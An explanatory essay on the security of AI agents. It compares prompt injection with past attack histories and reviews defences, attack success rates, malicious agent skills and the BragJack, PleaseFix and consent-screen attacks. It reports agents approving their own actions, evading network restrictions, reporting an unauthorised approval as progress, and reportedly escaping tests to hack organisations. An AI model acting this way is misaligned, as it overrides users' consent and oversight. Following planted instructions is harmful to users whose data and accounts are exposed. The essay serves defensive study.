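Defenders of the permission system can point out that its basic design has lasted. Mayrhofer and colleagues wrote that Android's basic model had been "refined but not fundamentally changed", and later versions have kept to it. Browser makers had to abandon plugins, but Google could fix permissions one defect at a time without breaking most apps. Each fix also reduced the harm from a user's next mistake. Someone who mistakenly gave a torch app their location in 2014 gave it permanent access at all hours, whereas today that access may end when they close the app.

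On this view, a feature that people use all day normally needs yearly repairs. The sandbox needs them too. Mayrhofer and colleagues report that 59% of the flaws that apps could reach in the kernel, the core of the operating system, were exposed through a single system call, which Android 6 restricted.

Critics can reply that nearly all the fixes to permission prompts take decisions away from users. Google stopped asking at installation, then let permissions expire, then blocked some requests before users saw them. If people could make these decisions well, Google would not need to take so many away. Google also found more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Play in 2025, all written for phones with a sandbox and prompts, presumably because enough people grant the permissions the apps request.

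The critics are right that permission prompts do little to stop deception. Cao and colleagues found that people are much more likely to refuse a request they did not expect. That protects them from an app that asks for more access than it needs, such as an alarm clock that requests their location. But a scammer can make the victim expect the request. For example, a caller may say that the bank's new security app will need to read the screen, so the victim is not surprised when the app asks for that permission.

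But the critics' conclusion does not follow for the whole system. Consent is still a good way to settle questions on which honest people differ, such as whether a weather app may know which town they are in, because Google could not answer correctly for everyone. When consent fails, the sandbox usually limits the loss to contacts or location, whereas a tricked PC owner has handed over everything. Accessibility services are the main exception, which is why Google has made access to them increasingly difficult.

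By the three measures used for the other routes, app permissions have not settled in cost, since Google and Apple are both adding staff, scanners and rules. They may have settled in volume inside the official stores, if Google is interpreting its falling totals correctly. There is no good figure for total harm, because Google and Apple count the apps and transactions they stopped, while people who lost money to the rest appear, if anywhere, in bank and police records.

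## Can an AI agent separate a stranger's instructions from its user's?

An AI agent can't yet reliably separate a stranger's instructions from its user's. It receives both in a single stream of text and has only its training to tell them apart. Android's sandbox protects a phone's apps from each other without relying on anyone's judgment, but a language model has no equivalent safeguard inside it.

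Models became much harder to fool during 2026, and developers can build barriers around a model, though not inside it. People disagree about how much of the problem better models and outside barriers can each remove.

### One stream of text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. When an agent summarises a web page, its software joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the page into one sequence of tokens, which the model then continues.

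Suppose Maria asks an agent to translate a letter from her great-uncle. The letter ends by asking the reader to answer in rhyme. The agent should translate that sentence along with the rest. If it writes a poem instead, it has mistaken her great-uncle's request for hers. Both are polite requests, and the only difference that matters is who wrote them. A human translator would rarely confuse the two, because one is in the letter and the other comes from Maria in person.

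Developers label the parts of a model's input, and companies train models to give a web page less authority than the user. But the labels are tokens like the rest of the input, and models only learn from examples to follow them, with no separate program to enforce them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several American universities, among others, reports that persistent attackers have consistently got past such labels.

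An agent that ignored every instruction in outside text would be safer but much less useful. A user who asks an agent to set up a printer wants it to follow the steps on the manufacturer's page. The agent therefore has to judge which of a stranger's instructions serve its user, and attackers try to mislead it.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Programmers have dealt with a similar confusion in databases. Programs use a language called SQL to request records from a database, and many early websites built each request by pasting a visitor's words into a line of SQL. SQL marks the end of a piece of text with an apostrophe, so a customer named O'Brien could break such a site by accident when the database tried to read "Brien" as part of a command. In an attack called SQL injection, someone could deliberately type text that worked as a command and then read or change the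 whole database.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a blank where the name belongs, and sends the name separately. The database interprets the command before filling in the blank, so it can only compare the name with its records and doesn't need to recognise hostile names.

Processors have a similar protection that lets an operating system mark an area of memory as writable or executable but not both, so data from a stranger can't simply run as a program. That stopped the easiest form of the overflow attacks that Schneier complained about in 2000, although attackers found ways to misuse code already in memory.

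The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025 that language models have no built-in way to separate instructions from data. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that there are no data or instructions inside a model, "only ever 'next token'". Detecting attacks, training models to favour the user and marking untrusted text all try to add that distinction. He thought it very possible that nobody would ever fully prevent prompt injection.

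He said that, unlike an ordinary confused deputy, which a programmer can repair, a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". He therefore advised owners to limit what a successful attack could do, and said an organisation that can't accept the remaining risk may have to do without a language model for that job. He also warned buyers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

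SQL injection also took a long time to decline, even though it has a complete fix. According to David C, researchers first described it in the 1990s, it peaked around 2010, and it became rare on websites only after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults. This history supports the view that better defaults work, since the attacks declined while websites kept using databases. It is less encouraging for AI agents, which companies are adopting quickly without a complete fix.

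Schneier was blunter. Willison (2025) quoted him in August 2025 as saying there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks".

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. Its ChatGPT Atlas browser has an agent that clicks and types for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared prompt injection to scams on people and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". According to Lang's *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), OpenAI was still treating the problem as a kind of social engineering in March 2026.

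If the trouble is that models lack a border between instructions and data, somebody might invent a model that has one. If prompt injection is more like a scam, a border would help less, because a stranger can mislead an agent without giving it any instruction. For example, a page might list the wrong bank account for a supplier, and an agent that treats the page strictly as data could still pay the wrong person, just as a database that uses parameterised queries can still store a false customer name.

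### Building the border outside the model

Developers can assume that a model will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions and restrict what it can do when that happens. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) proposed that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any potentially harmful action. They doubted that a general-purpose agent could meet this standard with current kinds of models, so they described narrower agents that could.

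In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. In one design, the agent writes a plan before it reads anything. It will read today's calendar, then email the boss's address. A stranger who has slipped a hostile invitation into the calendar can't add a step or change the address, but the invitation can still change what the email says, which could be embarrassing or worse.

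The six designs stop different things and have different costs.

| Design | What hostile text can still do | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results | Answering from what an action returns |
| The model fixes its plan before reading | Change the content of a planned step | Changing the plan after reading |
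| A separate model reads each document and returns only a yes, a no or a number | Get its own document misjudged | Passing on anything longer |
| One model has tools, and another without tools reads the untrusted text | Corrupt the text that passes through | Planning around what the text contains |
| The model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it | Change the content the program handles | Steps the program didn't foresee |
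| The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the first action only | Replies that depend on the exact request |

The third design suits an agent that searches a folder for invoices and emails them to the accounts department. In a careless version, one hostile file could make the agent send other files to the attacker. If a separate model reads each file, a hostile file can at most get itself counted as an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by sending a fake invoice.

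The best-known test of the fifth design is CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in 2025. One model turns the user's request into a program without seeing any untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text when the program needs something from it. The software running the program records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, and checks these records before the agent acts. The records are a version of the capabilities that Hardy recommended in 1988.

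On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, while an undefended system completed 84%. That is a small loss, but it would probably be larger for work in which each step depends on what the agent has just read, such as fixing a fault by following an online discussion.

Many agents instead ask the user to approve risky actions. OpenAI's agents ask before they buy something or send an email. OpenAI also has a security check, Safe Url, that covers Atlas and several ChatGPT features. Blockchain News reported that when Safe Url detects that private data is about to go to a third party, it shows the user exactly what would be sent and blocks the transfer unless the user confirms. This is better than most permission prompts because it concerns one specific action. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warned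 that tired or overloaded people would approve unsafe actions, and the behavior of Android users who had stopped reading permission lists suggests they are right.

### Limiting powers and tracking data

An agent can leak secrets if it reads strangers' text, has access to private data and can send messages out. Removing any one of these powers prevents the theft. David C passed on a simple version of this idea from a discussion between Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads something from a person, its powers should drop to that person's level. A company wouldn't give a stranger control of its mailbox, so an agent reading that stranger's email shouldn't have control of it either.

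Developers often fail to restrict agents enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven published attacks on AI products. All eleven involved a failure to control where information could go, and at least six involved an agent with more power than its task needed. It is also hard to find every route by which data can leave. In one case, data left through the address of an invisible image, and in another through a network command that looked too harmless to need approval.

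Data tracking is meant to catch such leaks by labeling each piece of data with its source and applying rules to the labels. Suppose an agent reads a private salary spreadsheet and a stranger's web page, then writes a summary. Nobody can tell which input influenced which sentence, so the summary has to carry both labels. Under strict rules, the agent may not send it outside the company because it is private, and may not act on it because it is untrusted. As the agent reads more, its output accumulates labels until the agent can do almost nothing. Researchers have proposed labels that record how much each source contributed, but the problem remains open.

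Someone also has to write the rules. An Android app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, but an agent gets a new task with each user request. Ordinary software also can't enforce a rule against sharing sensitive data until somebody defines "sensitive". Another language model could interpret the rule, but a stranger's text may fool that model as well.

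Some critics think that sufficiently capable agents will break out of such restrictions. They can point to an incident in which OpenAI's own agents, without any outside attacker, got around network restrictions during internal tests by going through a shared service. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the restrictions had gaps and that the incident shows the need to close them. That is true, but the same reply could be made after any failure.

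A better argument for fixed rules is that when developers narrow the list of permitted actions, everything already forbidden stays forbidden, as long as the software enforces the list correctly. Retraining a model offers no such assurance, and can make it less resistant to a stranger's instructions.

### Is better training enough in practice?

A company doesn't have to make prompt injection impossible if it can make it rare and difficult enough. OpenAI says it tries to do this for Atlas by training a language model to attack the agent and rewarding the model when an attack succeeds. The attacker tests an idea on a simulated agent, reads the agent's reasoning (which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders), and improves the idea before trying again. OpenAI then trains the real agent to resist the attacks that worked. In one demonstration, a planted email made an agent send the user's resignation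 instead of writing an out-of-office reply.

AI companies now publish how often such attacks succeed. The first figure below comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and Digital Applied (2026) took the Fable 5 figure from Anthropic's report. The rest come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The safeguards are extra checks that Anthropic runs around the model.

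| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Strong attacks chosen by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within ten, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Restricted coding tasks | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200, or 57.1% within 200 with safeguards |
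| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Web browsing | 31.5% per attempt, or 0.5% with safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Coding, with 200 attempts per scenario by an attacker that adapts | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark for text hidden in content, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | OpenAI's tests of hostile text in material the agent reads | 3.77% |

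These numbers can't be used to rank the models because the tests differ so much. Opus 4.6 looked invulnerable when coding but highly vulnerable when using a screen. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, but it was much more vulnerable to attacks in other people's text.

Models can be compared fairly only on the same test. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. Anthropic released the two models less than two months apart, and its *System Card* (2026) describes Opus 5 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on the external benchmark, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described Astra as "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies have since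 released newer versions, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the rates in the table are for models that are already out of date.

The zero for web browsing is impressive, but the true failure rate could be higher. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what an agent meets, a model that failed in 2.3% of scenarios would still have a 5% chance of passing them all. Opus 4.8 had also scored zero on 129 browsing environments, with Anthropic's safeguards on and extended reasoning off.

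Progress hasn't been steady either. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, but scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use tests. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, criticised Anthropic in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* for putting a reassuring headline over results that included weaker protection against prompt injection.

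A more serious challenge to the claim that training is enough came from *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The team designed new attacks for each defence instead of reusing old ones, and beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

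Two of the defences change only the text the model receives. One marks which parts of the text the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. Attacks from AgentDojo's fixed list succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers also held a contest with over 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

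Supporters of training can reply that Nasr and colleagues tested only whether each defence could be broken. The researchers deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power and said they weren't studying how hard each defence was to break. Security researchers usually test defences this way, but a criminal cares about the difficulty. The study also tested each defence separately, whereas an AI company can combine several.

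Their results don't show that Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra would fail as badly, but they do show that a low failure rate against known attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's April 2026 report on GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on one kind of connection. By August OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 with attacks from a model it had trained to invent them, so its newer numbers deserve more trust.

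### What a success rate of one in a thousand means

Suppose an agent reads one hostile page a day, and each page has a 0.1% chance of taking control of it. After 1,000 days, or a little under three years, the agent has read 1,000 hostile pages. If *p* is the chance for each page and *n* is the number of pages, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

which comes to 63%. The table gives the result for other assumptions.

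| Success rate per page | 10 hostile pages | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

This assumes that the pages succeed or fail independently, which they don't. If attempts on Opus 4.5 were independent, its 4.7% attack success rate for one attempt would imply 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. On some tasks, apparently every attempt failed. If a thousand pages all carry the same text, they will tend to succeed or fail together.

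The true risk to a single user may therefore be well below 63%. This is worse for users as a group, because millions of people use the same few models, much as nearly every Chrome user had Flash, and a text that works on one person's agent will often work on another's.

Attackers can take advantage of this by buying access to the same agent and testing different texts in private. Suppose each try costs 10 cents and one in a thousand works. The attacker spends $100 on average to find a text that works. If 1,000 other people's agents then read that text and it succeeds on half of them, the attacker controls 500. A customer who had read that attacks succeed 0.1% of the time would have expected only one hijacked agent, but that rate is an average over all attacks, and the attacker used one that had already worked in testing.

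Better training makes the attack more expensive in this example. If it cuts the success rate to 0.01%, the attacker has to spend $1,000, which is still cheap for 500 mailboxes. The crime would become unprofitable only if training cut the rate much further or if a successful text stopped working quickly.

An AI company could quite plausibly catch attackers while they practise, because their failed attempts pass through its servers. Staff can notice the attempts, close the account and train the next model on them. David C recommends watching for failed actions because an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right. Practice is much harder to notice if the victims' agents run on a model that anyone can download, because the attacker can then test attacks on their own computer.

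How much the 500 victims lose depends on what their agents can do. If only 50 of those agents can both read private files and write to strangers, only 50 can leak anything that way. The other 450 are safer, but they can't use the user's records to answer a customer's question, and many people want an assistant for that kind of work.

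## Which of the four histories AI agents resemble so far

So far, AI agents most resemble browser extensions, because criminals are already publishing hostile add-ons for them. Agents also read web pages that any stranger can write, much as people read email from strangers. However, most of the hidden instructions that researchers found on live sites in 2026 were pranks or attempts to win customers. Agents ask for approval much as phone apps do, but an agent can sometimes press the button itself, which is a new problem. Their defaults resemble those of Office before 2022, when one click was enough to run a stranger's macro.

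The record is short. Researchers staged most of the known attacks themselves, which shows what is possible but not how often it happens.

### One click from acting

Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, is the clearest case of a product that acts without asking for approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of safety features in agents already in use, gave it the highest autonomy rating of any product. Once the user had started a task, Comet carried on by itself, while OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent stopped for approval before sensitive steps. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, it filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds, without confirmation from the user.

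Most products are more cautious. Michael and Roesner tried five products from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026).

| Product | Who decides whether an action goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | The user, though the model sometimes approved its own action |
| Claude Cowork, which works on the user's files | The user, but old sessions keep any access they already have |
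| ChatGPT's ordinary chat | The user, every time, with no way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT's agent mode, which runs a remote browser | The agent |
| Codex, OpenAI's agent for the user's own computer | The user, unless they turn on automatic review by a model |

The researchers found no permission settings for agent mode, and it opened Gmail without the approval that ordinary ChatGPT needed. This seems to conflict with the approval stops described in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Perhaps OpenAI doesn't count reading mail as a sensitive step, or the product changed between the two studies.

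Agent products that ask before acting are roughly where Office was before 2022, with one click between the warning and the action. Microsoft then replaced the button with a slow, awkward override, which it could do because few people needed a stranger's macro. Agent makers can't easily copy this, because people who use an agent approve its actions all day and would soon give up on one that made each approval slow.

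The makers of AI agents have instead added optional settings that reduce how often users are asked for approval. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an automatic mode in which a model decides on approvals, and another mode that skips the checks altogether. Its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, has a setting called "Act without asking". *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Manifold found a flaw in July that let any other extension make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high under the default settings and critical for people who had turned on "Act without asking". Companies took a similar risk when they loosened Office's macro settings.

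In July 2022, Microsoft reversed a tightened default for two weeks after complaints. No agent maker seems to have done the same, but they have tightened few defaults.

### Criminals went for the add-ons first

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their files, mail and accounts. Its developers released it in November 2025, and by May 2026 it was the sixth most-starred project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Users extend it with skills, which are written instructions for a new kind of job and can include programs. Online marketplaces offer over a million skills, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026).

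In February 2026, three months after the release, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills. Criminals, by contrast, left Java's flaws almost alone for years before exploiting them. Hundreds of malicious skills out of a million is a tiny share, but it doesn't show how many people installed one, and a scanner finds only what it is built to detect.

Skills are also harder to review than browser extensions. An extension is a program, so a reviewer can at least read what it will do. A skill mostly describes how to reach a goal, and the model chooses the actions when the skill runs, so a reviewer can't tell from the text exactly what it will do. Pirch and colleagues note that the same skill can lead to different actions depending on the model, the task and whatever else the agent has read.

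Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw and three similar agents and found that all four repeated old mistakes. Each agent mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's input. Each also ran its file access checks with the same privileges as the part that handled incoming text, so an attacker who took over that part could bypass the checks. Operating systems introduced both kinds of separation long ago, and the researchers concluded that the same methods would fix many of the weaknesses, though some of what agents do would remain insecure by design. By then, OpenClaw had over 100 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws, 46 of them rated high or critical. As with Flash in 2015, that count partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws.

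Other criminals attack AI services through ordinary browser extensions. Security Boulevard's *LayerX Discovers Malicious Chrome Extensions Stealing ChatGPT Accounts* (2026) describes 16 extensions that took over their users' ChatGPT sessions. Fifteen were in Chrome's official store and one was in Microsoft's, and they appeared to belong to a single campaign. Their operators could read past chats and reach services the victim had connected, such as Google Drive and Slack, whereas a stolen password for one website would once have exposed only that website.

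An extension could also take control of the assistant itself. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports that the company Forever Security demonstrated this attack, called BragJack, on five products. The victim would have had to install the hostile extension, but it needed only two permissions that many ordinary extensions request.

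| Product | What the extension could do through the assistant | Official severity, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | Read files on the computer, take screenshots, turn on the camera and microphone | 8.8 |
| Comet | Control the agent, read files, take screenshots, see browsing history | None |
| Microsoft Edge | Control the agent | 4.2 |
| Opera Neon | Control the agent | None |
| Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | None |

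Forever Security considered Comet the worst case, yet the public catalogue has no entry for it, so anyone counting official entries would miss it.

An extension can normally change web pages but can't read the computer's files. Google took that kind of access away from Chrome's extensions when it stopped them from including plugins. The built-in assistants have that access, and BragJack let an extension use it through the assistant, which made the assistant a confused deputy.

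AI agents differ from plugins in who can fix the problem. Adobe controlled Flash, so browser makers could only contain it or drop it. Google and Microsoft wrote the assistants in their own browsers, and both repaired them. Dropping the assistants would also be harder than dropping Flash, because nothing else yet does what an agent does.

### Instructions on the open web

In 2026, several teams searched for text that strangers had planted for AI systems to read. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that stores 2 to 3 billion web pages in each monthly snapshot, for phrases typical of such text. A model then sorted the results, and people checked them.

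Most of what Google found was fairly harmless. Some site owners told AI assistants to change their tone, and others told them to recommend their business or to stay away. A small number of pages tried to steal data or delete files, but these mostly looked like experiments or pranks. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace they would triple in a year, though two measurements are weak evidence for a trend.

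*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. A few templates accounted for most of the instructions, and about 70% were in parts of the page that people don't see. In 5,200 trials, the 13 models tested followed the instructions at most 8% of the time. Small models given the page as plain text did worst, and models given the page with its structure intact followed the instructions less often.

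By comparison, Microsoft detected more than 7 billion phishing emails in every quarter of 2026. The units differ, since thousands of agents can read one page, but the gap is so large that criminals clearly still prefer to write to people. Google says this is because attacks on agents used to be difficult, and even a misled agent often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. It expected both to change soon. Agents are becoming more capable, and criminals are using AI to do more of their own work. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found AI doing hands-on work in live break-ins, including a criminal breach of several Mexican government agencies.

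Both web counts probably understate serious attempts. Google's archive leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and its search could find only familiar phrases. Someone who wanted to steal from a particular company would be more likely to send it an email or calendar invitation than to leave instructions on a public page for years.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found attempts with more worrying aims in data from its own systems, including making unauthorised payments, deleting databases and stealing information. It also reported what it believed to be the first real case of a scam page with hidden text meant to get past an AI system that checks advertisements, but it knew of no confirmed success against an ad checker in use. Unit 42 graded severity by what the attacker wanted, so a "critical" case may have harmed nobody. Help Net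 Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found hidden text aimed at AI systems on live sites in the same week that Google published its results. Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint both sell protection, so Google's less alarming account is a useful check on theirs.

Planted text can do more harm if an agent can carry information from one website to another. Since 1995, browsers have had a same-origin policy that stops one site from reading or changing another's pages. That is why someone can safely open a dubious site in one tab and a bank account in the next.

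In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested early in 2026 how well that policy held up in seven browsers with AI features. In ChatGPT Atlas, a hostile page got the agent to hand over content from another site. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet would be open to a similar attack if planted text fooled the model. In all four, the policy held only if the model resisted prompt injection. Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their AI less access and were safer.

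The demonstrated theft worked only if the sensitive site allowed other sites to embed its pages and had lenient cookie settings. The researchers were mainly concerned about the browsers' design. According to the University of Washington, where both work, nobody has a clear way to fix the problem without reducing what the browsers can do. Firefox's AI mode was the least risky of the seven and also the least capable. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reached a similar view and recommended extending the same-origin policy to the agents.

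Email defenders did best when they could refuse a whole type of file, such as programs. That doesn't work for a web page that an agent has turned into plain text, because an advertisement and the shop's own checkout button then look alike. Iqbal's INTACT system tries to restore the difference. It records who put each part of a page there, shows the model one part at a time, and lets the agent do to that part only what a browser would allow. For example, the agent can't make a purchase through a comment, because a comment isn't a button.

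In tests on 1,091 real web pages, 73.1% of attacks got through an ordinary agent's planning. With INTACT, 12.8% did, and each of those still needed the user's consent to succeed. If users approved nine out of ten of these requests without thinking, about 11.5% of all attacks would still succeed, so the protection depends partly on how carefully users read the requests. INTACT disrupted 3.7% of tasks.

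### When the agent presses the button

Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 proposed systems for letting users control what an agent may do. The designers mostly wanted little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement by ordinary software instead of a model. No system achieved all three. Only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later, something phones have allowed for years.

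The five commercial products either asked for permission constantly or let a model decide with little explanation. Under its "Needs approval" setting, the Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. The only way they found to prevent this was to block the tool completely. A phone app, however, can't give itself access to the owner's photos by inferring that the owner would have said yes.

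Nobody seems to have published a count of how often people approve an agent's requests without reading them. Michael and Roesner expect users to grant agents more permissions than they need, but they base this on earlier research into privacy choices, not on how people use agents. The closest guide is the Android research, which found that few people read the permission list. Agent users may read even less, because people installed apps only now and then but may approve an agent's actions dozens of times a day.

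The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab lists a study that proposes predicting users' decisions with a model, much as Wijesekera and colleagues suggested for phones in 2015. This would reduce the number of questions users are asked, but increase the number of decisions that no person made.

Approval also fails if a stranger can get around it. In August 2026 the Israeli company Zenity demonstrated a group of attacks called PleaseFix on five AI browsers. Calcalist reports that the attacks could steal information, take over accounts and gain control of the user's device without a click. According to PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval*, approval prompts did not reliably stop every attack, and the research did not confirm widespread exploitation.

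*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested the most direct way around a permission prompt, which is to have the agent approve it. The agents ran in a browser where the user was already logged in. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page, and a short note on that page led the agent to a consent screen where an outsider was requesting access to the user's account. In the other, the user asked the agent to finish setup work, and the page supplied an address that would receive the account's future billing events.

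| Condition | Runs in which the unauthorised change went through |
|---|---|
| Planted note, no defence | 73 of 73 |
| Harmless note instead | 0 of 92 |
| Planted consent note, and the model told that only the user's task can authorise access | 7 of 10 |
| Planted note, and the service checks each request against the user's task | 0 of 70 |

The last row matters most. The agents followed the note as before and sent the request all 70 times, but the service refused it because it had a list of what the user's task had named before the agent began. An ordinary program made that comparison, so nobody could get an exception by arguing for one. The check also allowed all 73 requests that users had asked for.

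A careful service might ask for the password again at the consent screen, but the test site Hossen built did not. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, and newer ones may refuse more often. Using the check in practice would also require every service to learn from the agent's maker what the user had asked for. Vague tasks are harder still, because a user who asks an agent to finish the setup has named no address. The check would then refuse a legitimate address as well as an attacker's, and the agent would have to come back and ask the user.

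The comparison with phones fails most clearly at the consent screen, which exists to make sure that the account's owner agreed. The 2017 Google Docs worm had to fool each victim into pressing the button, and some people must have noticed something odd and stopped. An agent in a logged-in browser could press it for the user, and in Hossen's tests one agent then reported the approval to them as progress.

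### Reasons to expect a better outcome

One objection to all these comparisons is that companies can now update software for everyone at once. Criminals exploited old copies of Java and Office for years after patches came out. Google fixed the Chrome part of BragJack in early January 2026, two months before Forever Security published the details. A company that runs a model on its own servers can update it without users installing anything.

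Fixes have not always been fast, though. Microsoft fixed the Edge version on 2 July, about six months after Google's repair. *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in July that the flaw Manifold had found in Claude for Chrome was still there after several warnings to Anthropic. OpenClaw runs on people's own computers, where old versions can stay in use. Fast updates also do little against feature abuse.

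Another objection is that the makers of AI agents know this history. Anthropic first released Claude for Chrome to only 1,000 paying subscribers, whereas Microsoft held no such limited trial for macros. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*, Anthropic's own testing had shown that attackers could trick such agents nearly a quarter of the time. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, by a member of a team that reported several such weaknesses, says that OpenAI adopted some of the team's recommendations in Atlas.

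Knowing the history doesn't remove the pressures that produced it. Roesner said companies were releasing these browsers because of competition, which is close to Schneier's explanation in 2000 for why software makers neglected security. The companies also responded unevenly to outside researchers. Brave, Google and Microsoft replied thoughtfully to Roesner and Kohlbrenner, but OpenAI declined their report and Anthropic did not answer. Trail of Bits said the makers of the products it tested had declined to coordinate publication.

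The strongest objection is that confirmed harm is still small. Google found few serious attempts, and Forever Security's and Zenity's attacks were demonstrations. Michael and Roesner cite two harms to ordinary people in 2026, both involving Meta. Hackers used its AI support bot to seize Instagram accounts, and its agent Muse gave out a user's home address without permission, which led a buyer to his house. Neither harm seems to have come from instructions hidden on a web page. The attackers addressed the support bot directly, making it a classic confused deputy, and Muse may have made a mistake.

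Seeing few early attacks on AI agents is weak evidence about their safety, because macros and Java also had few attacks at first. It could mean that the defences are working or that the attacks haven't started yet. Some harm may also go unnoticed, because an agent's requests come from the user's own account, and an investigator checking the records later would see a customer who had approved an app.

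### Where agents may be worse

Like a macro, an agent can hold many powers at once. This is a big change from phones, because an agent connected to mail, files and a calendar undoes much of the separation that Android keeps between apps. An attacker who tricks the agent once can reach all three. The theft of Drift's access tokens in 2025 showed how much a single connected service can expose, even one that is only a chatbot on companies' websites.

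Agents are also useful largely because they read what strangers write. A shopping agent that didn't read shops' pages would be pointless. As a middle course, an agent can read strangers' pages in a browser that isn't logged in to anything, which would let it compare prices but not pay.

The remaining worry is that approval requests slow agents down. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to book a trip and finishes in two minutes. If its owner spends six seconds reading each request, approving them all takes four minutes. Iqbal argues that asking about every step would defeat the purpose of an agent, so he would ask only about the riskiest ones.

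Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. Michael and Roesner cite a BBC report from July 2026 that Claude had escaped its tests and hacked three organisations. The four histories contain little that resembles this, because a macro or extension that did damage was doing what somebody had written it to do.

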